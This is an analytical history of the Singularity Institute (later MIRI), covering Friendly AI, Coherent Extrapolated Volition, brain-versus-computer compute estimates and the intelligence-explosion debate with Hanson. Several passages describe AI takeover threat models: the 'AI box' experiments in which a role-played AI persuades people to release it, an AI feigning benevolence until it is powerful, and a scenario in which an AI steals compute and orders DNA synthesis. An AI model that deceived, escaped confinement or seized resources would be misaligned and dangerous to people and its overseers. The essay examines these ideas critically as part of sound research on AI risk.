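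Yudkowsky's argument shows at best that leading researchers would know how to make an AI Friendly, but Hibbard was asking whether their employers would let them. Yudkowsky had the better case on enforcement. If the Guidelines were too vague to bind a company, they were also too vague for an inspector to apply, so Hibbard's agency would have needed different rules.

### A new aim in 2004

In May 2004 Yudkowsky changed the AI's intended goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky used the word, is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

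Yudkowsky then supposed that Fred was a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and asked what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, someone would have to work out what Fred would think after years of learning. But his present wishes still matter. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

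The AI would make this kind of prediction for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where the predictions agreed. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust a prediction. "Spread" was how uncertain the prediction was, "muddle" was how far a person's wishes contradicted each other, and "distance" was how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as he is now.

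The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if it predicted an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, it should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. If the predictions became too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

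In 2001 Yudkowsky had described his target as a mind with the philosophical sophistication of Martin Luther King, independent of its makers and able to reason about morality for itself. Now he wanted a process that would refer moral questions back to humanity. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, he explained that humanity's collective volition would make the decisions about the AI's own code, and was "not an external thing" for a separate AI to satisfy. The first version of the AI would ask people's extrapolated selves what they wanted to run in its place, and would replace itself or shut down if that was the answer. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no extra vote.

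Yudkowsky relied on this as a safeguard in case the programmers had chosen badly. But the AI would predict people's objections by the same method it used to predict what they want, so a fault in the method could hide the objections too. He conceded that the idea might prove impossible or ill-defined, and said he would not trust any design until he saw it work. Two days after writing the essay he declared it obsolete, because he had confused the AI's first step with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He left the mistake in the published text and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

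In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard considered the theory an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He still complained that Yudkowsky was ignoring the politics that would come before any AI based on the theory.

Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the work was specifying any aim at all without wiping out the human species, and that choosing the aim was easier. He wrote that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

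### When the institute turned to risk

From 2000 until 2007, when the institute changed it, the purpose it declared to the tax authority was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki, which cites the institute's Form 990s. MIRI lists a form for every year since 2000 on its *Transparency and Financials* page. A common summary of the institute's history is that its founders wanted to accelerate AI and that it turned to the risks only in 2005, when it moved to California. The declared purpose does not fit the claim that it turned to the risks only in 2005.

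The word "Friendly" would have been pointless if the founders had only wanted AI to come sooner. But the sentence states an intention to build something and doesn't mention reducing a danger. The first return also dates from 2001 at the earliest, so it is poor evidence of what the founders wanted in July 2000.

*Creating Friendly AI* is better evidence. In it Yudkowsky called AI an existential risk, Bostrom's term for a danger that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. He thought that most forms of unFriendly AI would cause extinction. The surviving copy is a later edition by MIRI, and somebody has altered the text. It is dated June 2001 but cites a paper from 2002 and gives San Francisco as the home of an institute that was then in Atlanta. However, two passages that Hibbard quoted from the policy chapter in May 2003 match the surviving copy word for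 word, so MIRI is very unlikely to have added the discussion of risk afterwards.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute wanted to speed up Friendly AI "both in absolute terms and relative to other important processes". He argued that delay would not make Friendliness any easier, because faster computers would let less and less competent people build an AI without helping anyone understand how to make it Friendly. In 2001, the institute's worry about the risk was therefore one of its reasons for hurrying.

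In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality, concluding that he only needed to build a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". By his own account, he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He was born on 11 September 1979, so he was twenty from September 1999 to September 2000. That period includes both his proposal for a Sysop in March 2000 and the founding of the institute in July.

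Timelines Wiki, drawing on his later writing, dates what he called his "coming of age" to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The two accounts could both be true if he admitted at twenty that an AI's morality might depend on its makers, but took another two or three years to see how difficult and dangerous that made the work.

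His writing at the time fits this reading. In the April 2001 email to McCullagh he said, "We *beg* people for the funding we need to start writing code." He also predicted then that Friendliness would be a small part of the programming. In the May 2004 newsletter, which asked for money to support his research, the Singularity Institute told donors that the theory of Friendly AI "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". The institute had gone from seeking money to start building to thinking it would be irresponsible to start. This was a much larger change than adding the word "Friendly" to its purpose, and it came at least nine months before the move to California.

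The institute's main change in 2005 was in its audience. After relocating in February, it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and at a conference on extending human life, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was co-editing. This may be where the date in the common summary comes from. The Wikipedia copy from November of that year mentions no recent turn to risk and traces the founding to discussions of "the great risk and opportunity of smarter-than-human intelligence". It reads as though a supporter wrote it, so it is weak evidence about 2000, but it suggests that people close to the institute in 2005 did not think it had just discovered the danger.

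### What the institute had made by the end of 2006

The institute mainly produced documents, nearly all by Yudkowsky. In May 2001 it published *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which set out the theory of AI that *Creating Friendly AI* relied on, and in April 2002 it released a fuller version, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. After that Yudkowsky wrote increasingly about how people should reason. In 2003 he published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising beliefs in light of evidence. He followed it with an essay on technical explanation in 2005 and *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* in 2006. This writing had some connection with building an AI, because in April 2003 he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented programmers.

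He also ran "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded twice in 2002 and once in 2005, but in his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he wrote that he had lost two later experiments and then stopped. The successes count against the idea that people could safely keep a superintelligence locked up and only talk to it, but they involved only a few volunteers arguing with a human who played the AI.

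The staff remained small. Christian Rovner began coordinating volunteers in September 2002. According to the Wikipedia copy, Tyler Emerson, the executive director, was the second full-time employee. Michael Anissimov started part-time as advocacy director in April 2004 and went full-time in August 2005. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, became the second official researcher in June 2004.

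In its May 2004 newsletter, the institute promised that all the money raised would go towards "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky". The first major donor had pledged $2,000, and a fundraising drive from July to October brought in $35,000. According to Reinhart, the institute ended 2004 with about $32,450. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and put him on a salary in 2006, when large donors began to raise its income noticeably. The institute reported starting 2006 with $95,105, but Reinhart calculated from the previous year's figures that it should have had $165,284. He thought it had probably left some of its 2005 expenses out of part of the return.

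The institute had not built an AI. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told McCullagh that it had no code and openly said so, and he was exasperated that people got angry about it. The one substantial piece of software it had started, the Flare programming language, came to nothing. According to the Wikipedia copy, the institute's analysts decided that inventing a language for AI showed ignorance of the theory behind the problem. In November 2005 the institute tentatively planned to use an ordinary programming language, C++ or Java, whenever full-scale work on the AI began.

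## The gap in speed and size between machines and brains

While Yudkowsky worked on the theory of Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute also had to explain to the public why machines might overtake people. It did so on a web page called *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The 2010 date is that of a full copy on a blog, but the original was one of two new pages that Yudkowsky announced in October 2002. The text fits the earlier date, because it gives the speed of current chips as about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, and by 2004 Intel was selling chips nearly twice as fast.

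### The institute's figures

The institute began with speed, noting that the fastest human neurons carry signals at 150 metres a second, while light travels two million times faster. Most neurons can fire no more than 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz chip goes through ten million times as many cycles. The institute thought even this comparison might overstate the speed of neurons, because most theories held that they convey information by how often they fire and not by each signal. It concluded that a millionfold speed-up in thinking should be physically possible "at the very least".

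A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking in just over 31 seconds. The roughly 2,400 years since Socrates would take it about 21 hours.

On size, the institute put the brain at a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between them, and conceded that this was an enormous amount of computing power by the standards of the day. But computers were catching up. The institute described Moore's law as a doubling every eighteen months in the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, and listed similar trends for memory, disk storage and Internet connections, with a typical doubling time of one to two years. By contrast, in five million years of evolution from earlier primates, human brain capacity had grown threefold and the prefrontal cortex sixfold, and nobody could now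 enlarge a brain any further.

Threefold growth is about 1.58 doublings, so on these figures the brain took 3.2 million years to double. Computers that doubled every eighteen months would grow about two million times faster, tripling in under two and a half years. The prefrontal cortex doubled somewhat faster than the whole brain, every 1.9 million years. These are averages, and the institute thought human evolution had sped up towards the end.

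The dramatic ratio between the two doubling times does not show when computers will overtake brains, which depends on how far computers have to go and how quickly they double. It makes no practical difference whether brains double every three million years or never. The institute gave a doubling time for computers but did not estimate how much computing a brain does.

The institute argued that machines might overtake people abruptly. Other writers expected the critical moment a few years after the first human-level AI, once Moore's law had made such minds two or four times as fast as people. The institute replied that the first AI might soon buy, rent or take over a large share of the computing power on the Internet, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times what it started with. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or fifteen years of Moore's law at once. The institute did not discuss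 how slowly computers scattered across the Internet exchange data, which means the added capacity would not necessarily speed up any single train of thought.

### Bostrom's forecast for hardware

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had already estimated how much computing a brain does. He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he wrote as 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He treated this as an upper estimate because the brain seems to be highly redundant, with large groups of neurons firing together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise.

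His lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina detects edges in an image, and programmers know how much computing a robot needs to do the same job. Moravec scaled that figure up to the whole brain and got 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. If capacity doubles every *T* years, the wait is *T* multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, which is about six for the lower estimate and seventeen for the upper one. Bostrom used two values of *T* and arrived at these dates for the best supercomputers:

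| Operations a second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015 | 2024 |

The arithmetic is correct to within about a year if the second row starts from the unrounded 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Bostrom added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

Bostrom trusted Moore's law for forecasts only up to about 2012. Beyond that, he thought, forecasters would have to ask what was physically feasible and accept more uncertainty. He expected the silicon technology of the 1990s to reach its limits around 2007, but the trend had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also complained that the law's meaning was unclear. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, had counted transistors, while others used the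 law to predict speed, and the two might not grow at the same rate. Bostrom proposed restating it as growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, after inflation.

He updated the paper with postscripts. In 2000 he reported that IBM was planning a machine for around 2005 that would exceed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In October 2005 the record was 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about a quarter of that speed, but enough to pass Moravec's estimate within the period Bostrom had given. The record had doubled about every thirteen months since 1997, close to the faster of his two rates.

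The upper estimate had moved too. A Swiss project called Blue Brain was trying to simulate neurons in much finer detail, and at that level a whole brain would need about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. Bostrom regarded this figure as a possible upper bound, not as what intelligence requires. After eight more years of neuroscience, his range had widened from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 200,000.

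Bostrom thought hardware was only part of what a superintelligence would need. He expected programmers to copy the brain's methods of learning, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand these well enough by 2012. He saw little future in backpropagation, a way of training artificial neural networks by tracing each error back through the connections that contributed to it, because he thought it worked badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now train large language models by backpropagation, so he was wrong about how the software would learn, though right that better hardware would revive neural networks. In 2008 he clarified that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

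In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a message to the Extropians in January 2001, Yudkowsky argued that the brain needs so many neurons mainly because each one is so slow, just as a spreadsheet would need massive parallelism if it ran on a 200 Hz processor. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence "by three or four orders of magnitude", and said he had worked out how to build a seed AI on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He kept to the institute's forecast of around 2008, or 2020 at the latest, and thought 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

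He offered no measurement to support the reduction. A fast processor can do in sequence what slow ones must do in parallel, but it still has to do all the operations. Speed reduces the computation needed only if the brain performs many operations that a faster machine could skip, and nobody knew how many there were.

### Does a faster clock make a faster mind?

In 2002 the institute wrote that chip speeds were "still increasing exponentially". That growth more or less stopped two years later. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of single processors grew about a hundredfold per decade until 2004 (a doubling every eighteen months) and about twofold per decade afterwards.

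Heat stopped clock speeds from rising as they had before. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as they raised the speed. Once they could not lower the voltage any further, a faster clock produced more heat than an ordinary computer could get rid of. If the institute's 2 GHz had gone on doubling every eighteen months, it would have passed 400 GHz by the middle of 2014. That June, Intel announced a desktop processor that ran at 4 GHz. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, found it only marginally faster than a 2004 model, though it had eleven times as many transistors.

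Transistor counts kept growing because manufacturers put several processors on each chip, so computers came to depend on parallelism, as brains do. The National Research Council knew of no other way to sustain growth in computing, but warned that programmers had not yet learned to split most tasks among many processors.

When the trend ended, chips' clocks still ran ten million times faster than neurons fire. Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a January 2024 post, that this ratio is misleading because almost nothing useful happens in one clock cycle. His example was the A100, a graphics processor that developers use to run AI. Fetching a number from its nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently.

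A large language model has perhaps 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications that must wait for earlier ones to finish. At 100 microseconds each, these 200 steps take 20 milliseconds for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at a time. The model therefore produces 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. A neuron firing at its maximum rate sends a signal every five milliseconds, so on Erdil's figures the chip's basic step is about fifty times faster, rather than the ten million times you would get from the chip's clock speed.

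Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people, although one chip could serve many users at once. When people replied that models write much faster than human authors, he agreed, but put the advantage at about twentyfold, compared with computers' advantage of more than ten billionfold in multiplying large numbers. In chess, a program on an ordinary computer around 1997 could match the best human players only if it had far more time to think than they did.

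The strongest reply came from an engineer who works on AI chips. Existing processors run neural networks slowly because they reuse the same circuits for different parts of the network. A manufacturer could build a separate circuit for every connection, and the engineer estimated that such hardware would run one to two million times faster than a brain. A network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, the A100's successor. Erdil objected that signals could not cross anything so large quickly enough, even at the speed of light. The engineer suggested using many small chips with optical links, but thought companies would not build such a system because they could earn more from slower chips that reuse their circuits.

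MIRI's leaders now make a smaller claim than the institute did in 2002. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares suppose that doing the work of one neural signal takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. If transistors switch at least a billion times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, a machine could then think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes, compared with 31 seconds under the 2002 claim.

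They present this as a claim about what is physically possible, and accept that scientists disagree about how many transistors it takes to reproduce a neuron's "decision" to fire. Erdil's objection concerned existing models on existing chips, so it does not refute that claim. They also wrote that the hardware of 2025 would be enough, which is harder to defend because much of the delay Erdil described comes from moving data around a chip, and their figure counts only the switching of transistors.

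Comparing the total work done by brains and computers makes more sense, because it accounts for the brain's many neurons. One method is to count how many synapses transmit a signal each second and compare this with the number of connections a supercomputer can follow in a standard test. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the result as a minimum for the communication that a simulated brain would need. Another method is to count arithmetic operations. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith described consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His figure falls between Bostrom's two estimates of 1997.

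An H100 chip does about as much arithmetic as Carlsmith estimates a human brain does. According to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If Carlsmith is right, it does as much arithmetic as 1.5 million brains, and the brains of the world's eight billion people together still do more than 5,000 times as much.

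### Has human intelligence stood still?

The institute compared machines with a human mind that does not change. In the website passage preserved in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, it described an "upper limit on intelligence" that had held since the species arose. Its Singularity page dated the last genuine improvement to a hundred thousand years ago and said that nothing in the human brain had changed since the fifteenth century.

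The psychologist James Flynn found in 1984 that average scores on American IQ tests had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade, and he later found similar gains in many other countries. Evolution cannot work that fast, so the causes must lie in how people lived, such as their schooling, health and nutrition.

These gains weaken the institute's case only slightly. An IQ score shows how a person compares with others who took the test, so a rise of 14 points does not mean that people became 14% more intelligent, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. Flynn doubted that people had become so much cleverer in general, and thought they had mostly grown used to the abstract classification and reasoning that the tests reward. The institute could also answer that it was talking about the design of the brain, which better schooling does not change.

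Tools and institutions are a more serious problem for the institute's comparison. The institute itself said that people can do far more than they could in the fifteenth century, although their brains have not changed. Computers are one result of that progress. Bostrom noted in 1997 that a new chip took about 400 engineers to produce, and that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on microchip research. Moore's law was therefore a record of what organised people could achieve with earlier computers. The institute compared this collective achievement with the size of one person's brain, which was bound to make the brain look slow.

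Bostrom answered part of this. He did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do many things much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Yudkowsky gave another answer around 2006. He agreed that learning makes people better at learning, but said that the brain making the discoveries stays the same.

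A person's own speed limits how much tools can help her. If she has to do a tenth of a job herself, no tool can make the whole job more than ten times faster. An AI that could do that tenth as well would escape this limit, and the gap between its speed and hers would then begin to matter. But the AI would face the same kind of limit whenever it had to wait for something outside itself. The engineer who defended very fast chips against Erdil accepted that the pace of the physical world would limit research long before it became a million times faster.

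### The extrapolations and the record to 2026

Computing for AI has grown faster than the institute or Bostrom expected. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in total.

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The remaining growth, a factor of about 3.4 a year, comes from using more chips and running them for longer. That is close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in the cost of training. Growth that relies on spending may not last as long as growth from cheaper chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects these to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could make up the difference by buying still more chips.

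Moore's law has held up best in the form Bostrom proposed. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is within the institute's range of one to two years, and the trend has continued well past the date at which he stopped trusting it. But Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

His dates for hardware also proved sound. By January 2024 a hundred H100s could together perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, though with less precise arithmetic than the supercomputers he had been tracking. AI companies could buy these chips. The Memphis data centre exceeds even the Blue Brain figure by a factor of about 75.

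Yudkowsky's forecast did much worse, because he expected a small cluster to be enough. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A brain working at Carlsmith's rate would need nearly 16,000 years to perform that many. By age twenty, it would have performed about an eight-hundredth of them, so a method that needs far fewer operations may exist, but nobody had found one by 2008 or 2020.

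## The gap in quality, and growth by self-improvement

The institute considered speed and size the less important part of its case. *What is the Singularity?* describes speeding up intelligence as "probably comparatively unimportant next to creating better intelligence". The institute thought people dwelt on speed because anyone can compare the speed of a neuron with that of a transistor, while a better mind is hard to describe. It accepted that running a mind faster would not make it smarter. It also thought one mind well beyond the human range would amount to a Singularity, even without a millionfold speed-up or a long run of self-improvement, because nobody could predict the future such a mind would make.

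### Twelve megabytes

The institute's evidence that quality matters was a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. "Humans are not just bigger chimps; we are better chimps," it wrote. A human brain is only three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its prefrontal area is six times as large.

The genetic difference is also small. The institute took human and chimpanzee DNA to be 98.4% alike. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, so the remaining 1.6% comes to 48 million. Each base pair is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 96 million bits, or 12 megabytes. The institute concluded that at most this much extra "software" turned chimpanzees into humans. On its figures, the relevant part should be even smaller, because many of these differences have nothing to do with the brain, and about half of them arose in the chimpanzee lineage after the two split.

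This is good evidence that a small change to a working mind can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence that such changes are easy to find. A change that takes few bytes to write down can still take a long search to find, just as a six-digit code can take a million guesses. The 12 megabytes were also changes to an ape that already had a working mind, and in 2002 nobody had built an AI equivalent to an ape.

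The institute dated the last real improvement in the human brain to a hundred thousand years ago, but most of what now separates a human society from a troop of chimpanzees came later, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. The genetic change made this possible, though a mind with the same advantage might still need a long time, or a great deal of other people's knowledge, to use it.

The institute also saw no sign that each smarter brain had been harder to evolve than the last. This observation later became central to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could keep improving itself.

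### The series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky's earliest argument for runaway growth was about speed. He made it at seventeen, in the 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". A later version, Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, still began with the question of what happens, if computing speeds double every two years, "when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AIs thinking at human speed then take over the work. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of research in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, so in theory computing speed becomes infinite four years after the AIs start work.

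In November 1996 Yudkowsky used this argument against Robin Hanson. Hanson had pointed out that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to achieve it, and he thought people knew "far too little to say that this isn't the case". Yudkowsky replied that an AI could overcome any such difficulty without becoming smarter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

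His reply assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which Hanson had questioned. A small change to the model shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If each doubling needs *r* times as much research as the one before, but also makes the researchers twice as fast, then each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the last.

| *r* | Years taken by the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Result |
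|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | Explodes at four years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 | Explodes at eight years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 | Fizzles |

The top row shows Yudkowsky's series, and the bottom row shows Hanson's worry. Both men could accept that AIs would do the research and that faster AIs would do it faster, but they disagreed about *r*, which neither had measured.

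The model also leaves out delays that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose that *r* is 1 but every new generation of computers needs six months in a factory. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and 9 months, and approach six months. Growth is very fast, with ten doublings in nine years, but it is exponential and never becomes infinite.

An intelligence explosion depends on four conditions. Someone must build an AI that can do AI research about as well as people can. Its improvements must make it better at that research, not just at tasks like chess or accounting. The difficulty of making further improvements must not grow faster than the AI's ability. Finally, the work must depend mainly on thinking, with little waiting for factories, experiments or deliveries.

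### From graphs to minds

Yudkowsky soon stopped treating the series as the meaning of the Singularity and went back to Vinge's meaning, the arrival of minds smarter than people. In July 2001 he reposted to the Extropians a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, had published in March 2000. A columnist there had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change and by steeply rising graphs of processing power. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge had meant something else, and that people had since confused several ideas because they all involved infinities or predictions. A curve fitted to world population, for example, goes to infinity in 2029 but has nothing to do with smarter minds. He now said that he and others had suggested "half-seriously" that computing speed would become infinite.

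After this change, the idea was a claim about smarter minds, so it was not refuted when the growth of chip speeds stalled a few years later. But the new definition lacked the rate of growth and the date that the series had given.

By 2010 the institute was stating the argument more cautiously. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short summary for newcomers, said that the pace of an explosion would depend on "two conflicting pressures". Every improvement makes AIs better at finding more improvements, but AIs will tend to find the easiest ones first. This conceded the point Hanson had made in 1996.

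They still expected the first pressure to prevail. They thought software was holding AI back, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also thought human intelligence was unlikely to be near any limit, because evolution had not optimised people for it. They described humans as the "first and possibly dumbest species" able to produce a technological civilisation, and compared them to the first molecule that copied itself, which mattered because it was first, not because it was good at copying.

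The institute worried about speed because it wanted time to make AI safe. An AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the energy and materials they need to live. It might also act benevolently until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. If it became superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could respond, nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake. The institute said it was too small to do all the necessary research, so it hoped to start programmes for others to continue. These included work on AIs whose goals stay stable as they change themselves, on safe brain emulation, on better institutions and on models of how AI might grow.

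In 1996 the explosion was expected to come entirely from faster computers, but in 2010 it was expected to come from software, with plenty of fast computers already available to run it. The steep rise in training costs shows that this surplus did not appear. But the institute was right that a developer with a capable model can run many copies of it.

The institute had also stopped expecting an intelligence explosion soon. According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which refers to events of 2011, Yudkowsky expected the explosion by 2060, half a century later than he had forecast in 2000. The same page lists other opinions, including one from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who put the probability of an explosion by 2100 between 0.2% and about 70%.

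### What happens when an AI reinvests its gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to define the question that the summary had left open. He called it the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI spends its thinking on getting faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it gain, and how much more does it gain by spending the extra thinking in the same way? He quoted Anders Sandberg, who in 2010 had reviewed mathematical models of accelerating growth and found hardly any that described an intelligence explosion.

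He illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came from later decays. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

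Fermi knew all this beforehand. He had calculated at which layer of bricks the pile would become self-sustaining, and he shut it down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers had no such understanding of minds, and so could not calculate when an AI's improvements would become self-sustaining or how fast it would then improve.

He described three possible outcomes, which correspond to the rows of the table above. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* might gain only the logarithm of *w*. If it invests 1,000 units, it gains 3 (in base 10). If it adds those 3 units to its investment, its gain rises to 3.0013, and after that it hardly rises. Engineers might be able to build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann,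 but it would cost more than it was worth, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up economic growth gradually, while in an "intelligence explosion" *k* is far above 1. Yudkowsky based the case for an explosion on evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more effort. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified".

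In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power until it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and then much faster computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that did not improve itself, largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, so this ability was not the sign of runaway intelligence that Yudkowsky had taken it to be.

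In the report, Yudkowsky wanted people on every side to write down the curve of returns they believed in, so that evidence about evolution, chess programs or chips could rule out some of the curves. He did not claim to have measured the returns himself. Asking for explicit curves was an advance on the 1996 series, because it turned a disagreement about the future into one about a quantity. It also meant that thirteen years after its founding, the institute regarded the main premise of its argument as an open problem.

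### Hanson's case for gradual growth

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had argued at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the discussion site LessWrong, they debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and MIRI published a book of the exchange in 2013. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's power.

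Hanson began by pointing out that the world already contains billions of clever people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and that its economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or exploding. He saw no reason to expect anything different from artificial minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies, each of which would help others make the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

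He thought growth could be fast. Ten years before the debate, he had calculated that machine intelligence might double the world economy in between a month and a year. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He expected any one AI to contribute only a tiny share of progress in computer science, and to gain far more from the work of other firms than from improving itself. The two men therefore disagreed more about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest than about how fast the world might change.

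Yudkowsky replied with his earlier point that the brains making the discoveries had never changed. Nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computing to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better ways of learning. An AI could make all of these improvements to itself, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

This is a good reason not to assume that the human record applies to AI, but it does not show what would replace that record. Yudkowsky's own evidence came from evolution, which is even less like a software company than the world economy is.

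He also argued in the debate that gradual growth was unlikely because it would need exactly the right amount of diminishing returns. The table partly supports him, since growth is steady only when *r* is 2. But growth looks steady for a long time when *r* is slightly below 2. If *r* is 1.9, the first ten doublings take 16 years, compared with 20 for steady growth. And if every step includes a fixed wait, growth settles into a steady exponential for any value of *r* below 2. So gradual growth doesn't require as exact an amount of diminishing returns as Yudkowsky thought.

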